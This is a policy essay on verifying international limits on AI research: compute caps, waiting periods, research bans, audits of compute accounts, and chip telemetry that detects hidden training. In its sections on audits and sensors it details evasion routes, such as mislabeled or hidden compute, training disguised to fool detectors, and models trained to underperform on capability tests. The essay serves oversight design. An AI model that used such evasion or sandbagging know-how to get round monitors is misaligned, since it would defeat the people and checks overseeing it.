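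The state must describe such research in general terms and give its location if it funds, authorizes or controls the work. For other work on enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of nuclear waste, it must make every reasonable effort to provide the same information. Theoretical and basic research is exempt. The IAEA may not verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but it can seek access to resolve a question or inconsistency in them.

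When South Korea made its first declarations under the Additional Protocol in 2004, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Its existing safeguards agreement already required it to report those experiments because they involved nuclear material. But the protocol's new reporting requirements gave officials a reason to ask their own laboratories about past work.

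An AI agreement could likewise require developers to list their research programs, sites and sponsors. A dishonest developer could leave out a program, but that would itself be a violation, and an inspector could establish it from a document or a witness without first deciding whether the research was dangerous. The list would not show that anyone had broken a limit on the research itself. Its scope would also be harder to define than in the nuclear case, because the protocol can name the few, well-known stages of the fuel cycle, while AI research keeps branching into new areas. An exemption for theory would be riskier too, because a new idea in AI may take only a few lines of code to use.

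### A ban on computer models

Section T of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal comes closest of these precedents to a limit on AI research, because it banned work done on a computer. Iran agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The section also covered some physical equipment, including multi-point detonation systems and specialized cameras for studying explosions. Iran could use that equipment for non-nuclear purposes if the deal's Joint Commission approved and the use was subject to monitoring. The clause on computer models had no such exception and no procedure for checking compliance.

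In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said publicly that the agency's tools for Section T were limited. He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other parts of the deal, but he saw no such commitment in this section. Russia considered the section outside the agency's mandate. Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, responded that without inspections the deal was an empty promise. When the United States left the deal in May 2018, the parties had announced no agreement on how to check the section.

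Even with a clear mandate and full access, inspectors would still have had to find a simulation on ordinary computers, whose users could move or delete it. The IAEA did not conclude until December 2015 that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, and it relied heavily on information from member states. An AI agreement should give each prohibition its own declaration, right of access and named inspector, along with a duty to keep the records the inspector will need.

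### Chips but no isotopes

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because work with uranium sheds microscopic particles that they may find by swabbing a wall long after the operators have removed their equipment. An AI experiment leaves files, which staff can erase, and perhaps an idea that someone remembers, but the chips show no sign of what they computed.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. They expect AI agreements to be roughly as verifiable as the earlier agreements they resemble on similarly sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy. Rules about the computations inside a data center are a new problem, and Harack and colleagues rate them as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious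 effort.

Counting chips would not be enough to verify a limit on AI research, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and test a training method in the afternoon. An inspector with an accurate count would know how much research was possible, but not how much took place. Scher and colleagues therefore propose tracking chips and monitoring their use, and verifying the limits on research through interviews and whistleblowers, among other sources. They would also restrict research that could endanger the verification methods. The ABM Treaty had a milder rule, which banned each side from deliberately hiding things from the other's satellites and sensors.

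Daley also sees a difference in the parties' motives. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country might have no comparable reason to accept restraint, however good the inspections were.

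## Writing a limit that inspectors can check

The drafters of a research limit have to choose what inspectors will measure. Proposals so far include research topics, shares of compute, dates, test scores and estimates of risk. Each choice leads to different disputes and leaves developers some way to obey the wording while carrying on much as before.

### A ban on listed research

Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban categories of research that advance toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. The ban would cover parts of machine learning and could later cover more. Under Article IX, each country would need an agency that knows the researchers working close to the forbidden topics, tells them where the boundaries are and penalizes violations heavily enough to deter them. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting and containing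 restricted discoveries made by accident during permitted work.

International inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones, and track their jobs and whereabouts. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. A note to the draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant compute budget. Inspectors could closely track a group of that size, but tracking the thousands of people Scher counts would be much harder, and neither figure includes AI agents.

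Most disputes would be about the content of the research. Even if the drafters define the ban by results, nobody may know whether an experiment advances toward superintelligence until well after it has finished. A developer could also describe an efficiency project as product engineering, and an auditor might be unable to refute this even after reading all the code. The ban's one clear advantage is that it would forbid small experiments by human researchers. The work behind the Transformer, for example, would use almost none of a compute cap, and a rule about which models may do research would not affect it.

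### A cap on capabilities compute

A cap lets inspectors check a total instead of judging each project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its compute on capabilities. The paper's plan would cut that share to 20% and raise the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Inspectors would see records of the company's jobs and the chip-hours each one used, and an independent auditor would check the totals.

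The result depends on which jobs count. Dean and Larsen count compute that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also helps safety. The central cases are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports all of these. They concede that this is hard to define crisply, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it reports as something else.

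Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw that boundary. They set three requirements:

- Cutting the compute spent on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- It should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the definition.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

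Counting everything an AI company does would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would drop either exemption if it made the definition too hard to apply. When in doubt, they would count a job that may be harmless to avoid missing a useful one. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

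That last assumption works for a cap, because a tiny job barely changes the total, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. Preferring to overcount also has a drawback, because a company in a race has a reason to cut borderline safety work first if that work uses up the same budget as capabilities research.

A developer could comply with a cap on research compute and still defeat its purpose. If the cap is a percentage of the company's compute, a company that doubles its chips can double its research compute without exceeding the cap, so an agreement meant to last for years would need an absolute ceiling too. A company could also stockpile training data before the cap takes effect, or have an outside firm generate data on compute that counts as serving customers and then buy the data. To close that last route, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes in *How to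 pace the US frontier* to bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. The group also warns that a long international slowdown could leave a large amount of compute in other uses. If the agreement collapsed, developers could switch all of it to research at once.

### Exempting safety research that developers publish

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about the work than regulators do and most projects involve both. It suggests that auditors check whether a company has published the work instead of judging its purpose. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It could still use the safety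 compute for capabilities research, but it would pay for all of that research and share the benefit with every competitor.

Full publication could make the safety research worse, because a company that had to release all its code would probably keep its production code and best algorithms out of the experiments. The results would then be less informative about its real models. The group proposes to begin with a safety minimum of about 5%, small enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, with pre-approved exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, and the auditors, who would see the complete records, would make sure that any capabilities progress was still published. The minimum could rise to 25% once the arrangement worked.

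Publication weakens the motive for doing capabilities research on safety compute, but any discovery still spreads. The group assumes in its modeling that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the amount the rule openly allows. The exemption also conflicts with Article IX of MIRI's draft. If a safety team finds a much cheaper way to train models, Article IX calls for containing the discovery, while the publication rule would release it to everyone, including states outside the agreement. An agreement that combined the two would have to specify which rule applies.

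A minimum for safety compute doesn't by itself limit capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. A minimum may still be worth having, because in Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. But a government that wants to slow capabilities research must also cap it, or set a minimum for customers like the one the AI Futures Project proposes.

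### A waiting period for new models

Amodei has made the best-known case for a waiting period, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes it at length. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, which he thinks no company should attempt. He looks for a principled line in between, and proposes that a significantly more capable frontier model should not be used to help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.

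Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed pretraining of that model from November to January. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested a wait of about nine months.

An inspector would need to know when a model finished training and which model did a given piece of research. Both are matters of fact, although proving a model's age is a separate technical problem. The inspector would also have to judge whether an agent's activity was AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make that judgment with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

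A waiting period does not remove the need to account for compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

The parties would probably argue most about what counts as a new model. Developers can improve a model in many small steps, none of which makes it "significantly" more capable than the one before, so a rule that uses that word might never trigger the waiting period. Without the word, every minor update would restart it. The drafters must also decide whether the wait applies only inside the company that built the model. If it does, another developer could buy access and use the new model for its own research from the first day. The narrower rule would still have some value, because the public would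 see what a model can do before its developer used it to help develop the next one.

### Ceilings on capability and on risk

Unlike a waiting period, a fixed ceiling on capability does not expire. It would bar models from AI research if they scored above a set level on, for example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Inspectors would test each model and then check which ones had done research. The obvious way to evade the rule is to train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. A harder problem is that a model may achieve far more than it did in testing when it has better tools or when a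 thousand copies work together, and the developer would not have broken the rule.

Amodei also wants to link capability to safeguards by blocking models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", a phrase that Lifland quotes. The proposal follows from Amodei's belief that the danger depends heavily on how developers build and control AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. If he is right, a uniform cap would hold back a careful company as much as a careless one. Lifland doubts that anyone will know how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. He thinks reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement.

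The most direct rule would cap the risk itself. The AI Futures Project describes outside assessors, with an employee's access to each company, who would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to catastrophe. Its example is a limit of about 1% a month for each of three frontier companies. If all three ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group calls this enormously high and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It picked the 1% limit because it thought that full-speed development might carry a 75% risk and that the United States could reduce this to around 40% on its own while staying ahead of China.

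A ceiling on risk would reward a company for withdrawing a model that misbehaved, or for choosing a safer design that needs more compute, neither of which helps it meet a cap. But inspectors cannot measure a 1% risk. Two competent assessors could give very different estimates from the same evidence, and companies would press them for low ones. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and no one could prove that the judgment was biased. Washington and Beijing would struggle even to agree on the assessors. The AI Futures Project originally thought a risk ceiling was the ideal system if governments could run it well. By December, Lifland was referring readers to a newer post from the group, which argues that a ceiling is not the right approach for now.

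Any of these rules could also be conditional. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests naming the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Companies would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere only once they crossed a threshold. Governments that disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on thresholds, since those that expect little automation would expect never to reach them. IFP leaves open whether the rule should cover research above a certain speed or research into particular abilities, and inspectors could not start work until someone decided this.

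### How much delay the rules might buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long a waiting period would delay two milestones. The first is the full automation of AI research by a system as good at it as the best humans, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. This would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

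The six-week postponement of pretraining does much less. In the same model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. The rule may therefore be close to useless, even though an inspector could check the start date of a large training run more easily than almost anything else discussed here.

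A cap appears to gain more time. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They think this is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up something more durable. The year and the two months refer to different milestones, so their ratio doesn't show how much more effective the cap is. All of these figures come from a single group, which wants AI development to slow down and whose model relies on its members' judgment about many unknown quantities.

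The difference in direction makes sense, though, because a tight cap takes away most of a company's research compute from the first day, while a waiting period takes away only the advantage of the newest model over a slightly older one. That advantage is modest while progress is slow and grows as progress speeds up. The AI Futures Project sees this as politically useful, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to be a small burden. The growing effect is also a reason to want a waiting period in place late in the process, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

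In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) judged caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they said they might change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two to get the immediate slowdown of a cap and the longer-term benefits of a waiting period. They also thought the difference was small enough that if one option is clearly more feasible, governments should choose it. For an international agreement, feasibility probably depends on what inspectors can see. A waiting period needs compute accounting anyway, so adding a cap would give inspectors relatively little extra work.

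### Six jobs under three rules

The choice of rule matters even for routine work. The table applies three rules to six jobs at an AI company. The ban comes from MIRI's draft, the cap uses Dean and Larsen's definition, and the waiting period follows Amodei's wording. The last column assumes the job uses a new model still within its waiting period.

| Job | Ban on restricted research | Compute cap | Waiting period |
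|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's coding agent | Allowed, unless the customer is doing restricted research | Not counted, unless the developer trains on the results | Allowed, unless the customer is improving frontier models |
| Making inference faster | Disputed | Counted | Disputed |
| Generating synthetic training data | Disputed | Counted | Forbidden if the data will train a future frontier model |
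| An interpretability experiment, which studies a model's inner workings | Allowed | Not counted if it hardly helps capabilities | Allowed on the same condition |
| An evaluation of a model's abilities | Allowed, unless it is part of restricted research | Depends on its purpose | Depends on its purpose |
| A reinforcement learning run | Restricted if the method is new | Counted | Disputed |

Faster inference serves customers, but it also lets a company run more research agents on the same chips, so Dean and Larsen's definition counts it. Under the ban, someone would have to decide whether a general efficiency gain is an advance toward superintelligence. Under the waiting period, they would have to decide whether a model that runs more efficiently has enhanced capabilities, a case very similar to Amodei's own example of unremarkable work.

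The rules differ most clearly in how they treat synthetic data. A company that generates data by a familiar recipe is arguably doing production, which a ban on research might not cover. The cap allows the company to generate the data but counts the work against its budget. The waiting period delays the work by three months unless the company uses an older model to generate the data.

The reinforcement learning run is also difficult because the model produces its own training data, by attempting tasks and learning from the attempts that succeed. A waiting period, read literally, might forbid a developer to finish training its own model. If the rule exempts such runs, a developer could keep one going for months and call everything it produced the same model. Under MIRI's draft, a run that uses a known method would instead fall under the separate limits on training compute.

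A single borderline case, such as the evaluation, can greatly change the share of compute that counts toward a cap. Suppose the six jobs use equal amounts of compute, the developer does not train on the customer's results, and the interpretability work has no use for capabilities. The company would report 50% of its compute as capabilities research if the evaluation checks for dangerous abilities before release, and 67% if the evaluation compares two training methods. The test questions and chip-hours could be identical in both cases. Dean and Larsen would have companies record whether the output of each inference job feeds into training. That would settle some borderline cases, but not this one if the scores influenced only a researcher's choice of what to try next.

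## Accounting for compute and auditing declared budgets

To check a compute cap, an auditor needs to know how much compute a developer had and how much of it went to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen propose getting both figures from a verified compute allocation disclosure, in which a company regularly reports how it used its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. They published the proposal quickly in November 2026 because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail. But the general idea is widely shared. The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties of AI development that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

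### From job logs to a published figure

The company starts with a list of all the chips it uses and logs every job that runs on them. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the chip-hours. For a research job, the entry also names the owner, the code and the datasets. For inference, it names the model, the account that called it and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and it records whether the output feeds into training. Dean and Larsen give sample entries, including these four:

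| Type of job | User | Chip | Chip-hours | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An employee | GB200 | 96,000 | – | A training script and a web dataset |
| Customer inference | A customer's key | TPU v7 | 310 | m5 | 41 million tokens |
| Internal inference | An internal key | H100 | 45 | m6-preview | 6.2 million tokens |
| Monitoring | Safeguards team | H100 | 8 | A misuse classifier | 41 million tokens |

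An auditor can check such entries against one another. The misuse classifier processed 41 million tokens, the same number the customer's job used, as expected if it screened that job. Under a waiting period, the auditor would examine the internal entry most closely, because someone inside the company is using a preview of a new model.

Each research entry also links to the jobs and agents it started and to the agent, if any, that started it. Automated research would be very hard to account for without these links. An agent may run inference for hours to plan an experiment before launching it, and without the links that inference would look like any other internal use.

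The company then converts its chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. For example, a company with 50,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips, each counted as 2.5 H100s, has 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it does all its research on 6,000 of the newer chips, research takes 15% of its compute. The share would be 16.4% if each newer chip counted as three H100s and 13.3% if each counted as two, so a company close to its cap would have a reason to argue for a low conversion ratio.

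No single ratio is right for every job. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a new chip that supports the shorter format has an extra advantage over an old one that doesn't. Chip-hours also don't measure how much of a chip's speed is used. Training a language model typically achieves between 20% and 60% of a chip's peak speed, so one company could get three times as much work as another from the same budget. Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its ratios, but an international agreement should probably fix them in advance.

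Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen define broadly, and everything else. The company separately estimates idle compute, which covers spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work.

The published report might appear every two weeks. Besides giving the totals, it would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want companies to face consequences for misreporting. They would first have companies report the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive who is answerable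 for the figures will want to check them internally first.

Their example shows how much a cap would change a company's report:

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
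| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

Customer traffic that later becomes training data counts as capabilities work, which is why the totals are slightly higher than the research figures.

### Why other limits need the same accounts

Dean and Larsen argue that any rule that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or labor, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Since a company could evade either kind of rule by using hidden or misreported chips, Lifland concludes that an audit has to establish both that the chips the auditor can see did what the company says and that the company isn't using any others.

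This applies even to rules that never mention compute. To verify a waiting period, an auditor must make sure that no internal job runs the new model and that the company isn't getting its research done through models that it or a competitor has released to the public. A rule that requires monitoring of AI agents has the same weakness, because a company could switch the monitors off on hidden chips. Lifland makes an exception only for extreme measures such as shutting off the chips altogether.

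The argument is more convincing for the inventory of chips than for the classification of every job. An inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs needs to know where the chips are and whether thousands of them are working together, but may not need to know why an employee ran a small experiment. Lifland anticipates this objection, noting that if a rule delays only training runs, better algorithms accumulate unused in the meantime. They could then produce a burst of progress when training resumes, or a rival could steal them. To prevent this, a government has to slow research as well, which requires the full accounts.

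Lifland considers public disclosure useful but not essential. This could matter in an international agreement, because a government might let inspectors see figures that it would never let a company publish.

### One month, 100,000 chips

A slowdown would put companies under significant pressure to cheat, and Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify one. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The seriousness of a 6% error depends on what it is a share of. The following example treats it as a share of all the company's compute.

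A company with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A 15% cap, the level in Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay, allows it 10.8 million chip-hours of capabilities research. Its report might look like this:

| Use | Share | Chip-hours | Equivalent chips running all month | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 56% | 40.32 million | 56,000 | Invoices, token counts |
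| Monitoring for misuse | 11% | 7.92 million | 11,000 | Token counts of the traffic screened |
| Capabilities research | 15% | 10.80 million | 15,000 | Job logs, code, datasets |
| Other research | 11% | 7.92 million | 11,000 | Code, results |
| Idle | 7% | 5.04 million | 7,000 | Power meters, repair tickets, delivery dates |
| **Total** | **100%** | **72 million** | **100,000** | **Purchase and rental records** |

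An error of 6% of the total is 4.32 million chip-hours, or 6,000 chips running all month. If all of it was hidden research, the company used 21% of its compute on capabilities and exceeded its budget by 40%. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans a training run. If the 6% applied only to the research budget, the error would be 648,000 chip-hours, or 900 chips.

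Even the larger error would leave most of the slowdown intact. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, with research labor unchanged, cutting capabilities compute from 66% to 15% would reduce progress to about 51% of its former pace, and cutting it to 21% would reduce progress to about 60%. A government that wanted to be sure the actual share stayed below 15% could set the reported limit at 9%. The same error would weaken a ban on research far more, because 6,000 H100s could supply 750 teams with eight each, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible with eight.

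The records needed to expose the 6,000 chips depend on how the company hid them. If it reported them as idle and calculated idle time by subtracting logged jobs from total capacity, the two will always add up to the total, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the chips were not working. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 6,000 busy chips would use about four megawatts. Meters on the racks should show this, but the site's total electricity bill might not, because power use also varies with customer demand.

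A sensor on each chip's power supply could give still finer evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on the current that a chip draws when idle or doing inference. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the detector can fail silently if the recordings it learns from include forbidden training. It would also probably miss research agents running inference, since it treats inference as permitted.

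If the company reported the work as serving customers, its invoices would not match the report. In Dean and Larsen's sample entry, 310 chip-hours handle 41 million tokens. At that rate, 4.32 million chip-hours would handle about 570 billion tokens, and the company could not show a customer for any of them.

If research were mislabeled as safety work, the chip count, power readings and invoices would still agree, so the auditor would have to look at what the jobs did. If 4.32 million of the 7.92 million chip-hours of other research were mislabeled, more than half of the 30 projects in the published sample should have false labels. Even if only 5% were mislabeled, the work of about 550 chips, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one such project. But the auditor also has to recognize it. If auditors recognized only one in ten such projects, the chance of catching any in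 the 5% case would fall to about 14%.

The company might also have left the 6,000 chips off its list. It would then have 106,000 chips but declare only 100,000, and its records of how it used those could be perfect. At 2025 prices, the missing chips would have cost almost $190 million, so an auditor might find them in the company's financial accounts or a supplier's sales records. Auditors can use copies of network traffic and reruns of sampled jobs to test the logs of known machines, but not to find unknown ones.

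### Where the accounts can mislead

Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he thinks they also seem "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen share this concern. They single out misclassifying capabilities work and using outside compute because neither requires explicit deception. A manager who needs to stay under the cap may give every doubtful project the more convenient label. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly deny both practices in each report. A misleading label would then make the report false, and someone could be held responsible for it.

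Research can also go uncounted through customer traffic. Serving customers is permitted work, but their conversations may later become training data, either directly or in paraphrase. The log should record any such reuse, and an auditor can check the log by asking where the datasets in later training runs came from.

When a developer gives work to an outside firm, that work appears in the firm's accounts if the firm keeps them. The developer's records would show the payment and the arrival of data or code. A developer could also split its work among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small part. Seferis and Fist judge in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that authorities could probably detect such splitting using information available to cloud providers. Under an international agreement, this would require providers in different countries to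 share that information.

Work done before the cap takes effect does not count toward it. An auditor who finds a large synthetic dataset therefore needs to know whether the company generated it before the cap took effect or secretly afterward. To make that possible, the parties could require an inventory of models and datasets on the day the cap takes effect, much as a company's first accounts need an opening balance.

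Privacy also limits the audit. Under some customers' contracts, the developer does not retain what they send or receive. For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log would contain the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no transcript. An auditor could confirm that such a customer exists and pays its bills, but could not read the exchanges to find out whether the customer is doing the developer's research. If these customers accounted for a fifth of the customer traffic in the example, the auditor could not read the content of about eight million chip-hours of work, almost twice the 6% error.

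The auditors also need money and independence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation organization METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI, the company under examination, paid for the credits. California's SB 813 provides for certifying independent verifiers by 2028. Even a certified American firm would be unlikely to satisfy the Chinese government if an American developer paid for the audit, so an international inspectorate would probably need its own budget and computers.

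### Minimum shares instead of a cap

The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. With these minimums, the company has to show that a doubtful job served a customer or produced published safety work, whereas under a cap the auditor has to show that the job was capabilities research. Any compute the company cannot justify counts against the remaining 5%.

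The smaller remainder requires more accurate accounts. For the company with 100,000 chips, 5% is 3.6 million chip-hours, less than the error of 4.32 million calculated earlier. Hidden research the size of that error would raise the true share from 5% to 11%. The percentages would also have to refer to compute in use, because a company with 7% of its chips idle could not devote 95% of its total capacity to customers and safety.

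Auditors with access similar to a senior employee's would check that the customer traffic was real. The group adds that interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. If the company did not publish its work, auditors could instead confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights it produced. The government would adjust the minimum accordingly, but this would require the judgments about content that the publication rule was meant to avoid.

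Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause on frontier development. It would be relatively simple to enforce because any training would be a violation. But companies could stockpile data before the pause and keep making inference more efficient.

An agreement would have to fix the shares before anyone knew how productive safety research would be. In Gan's model, committing to constant shares that early does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes it does advance them, so governments should be able to revise the shares.

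Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers has another drawback in an international agreement, because a military or government laboratory may have no outside customers. A cap on capabilities research could apply to such a laboratory without change.

### Verifying the compute behind a training run

Erben and colleagues' study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre addresses a narrower problem. Developers must notify the Commission when a model passes the EU AI Act's training compute threshold, and the Commission needs a way to check the figures it receives. The study presents the researchers' own views, not the Commission's position.

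One recommended way to check training compute is to compare two independent estimates. The first multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed achieved. The second multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by about six, because processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about four more.

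For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the second method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days at 40% of peak speed to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor could look for a run of roughly that length in the cluster's records. Electricity use could provide a third estimate.

Two honest estimates of a run's compute can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, so a developer could understate its compute considerably without the comparison revealing it. They also acknowledge that comparing the estimates cannot detect fraud, because every figure comes from the developer. If a developer changed the reported run length and number of tokens by the same proportion, the estimates would still agree.

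Cloud providers could supply independent figures on compute use, since they already collect usage data for billing. The data put an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run, but they are less useful when the provider and the developer belong to the same company. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. The study suggests considering a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for data to prove compliance.

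Erben and colleagues also make two recommendations that conflict with what a research cap requires. They would let developers report averages for a whole cluster, because hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every 30 minutes and logs for each chip would be unwieldy. They also warn against excluding safety training from the count, because it is often hard to distinguish from capabilities work. Both recommendations make sense for a threshold on training compute, where only the amount matters. A cap on capabilities research also depends on what each job was for, which hardware totals do not show. When two jobs share a chip, the usual measurements also do not show how much of its capacity each used.

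## Telling automated research apart from ordinary inference

Suppose a power company and a software firm rent the same AI model. The power company's agent is rewriting the program that trains the company's demand forecast, and the software firm's agent is looking for a cheaper way to train language models. Both agents read code, edit it, start a short training run and study the result. An agreement might permit the power company's work and forbid the software firm's.

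Physical signals, such as power draw, memory use and traffic between chips, can help an inspector separate training from inference. Job records show who ran each job. But to tell an agent doing AI research from one doing ordinary work, the inspector needs to see the agents' prompts, tool calls and code.

### What sensors can detect

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts text. A backward pass then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an update changes the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it uses roughly a third as much energy per token as training.

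Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's built-in readings reveal these differences. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The jobs included training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. Their classifier used half-minute stretches of these readings to separate training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. At that error rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment in a data center with 100,000 chips running inference.

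Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier, using 20 families of disguise. It caught about 95% of disguises it had never encountered when their designer had not seen how it worked, but only 43% to 87% when the designer could study its internals. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, which was much harder to hide because the chips exchange data in recognizable patterns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) predicts that such patterns will help identify frontier-scale training too, but Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips. They also assumed that the owner cannot falsify the readings.

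An inspector who doesn't trust the readings can measure the current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Four ways of disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect went unnoticed 12% to 52% of the time, but adding a rule that checks for the dip in current during the weight update raised detection to at least 98%.

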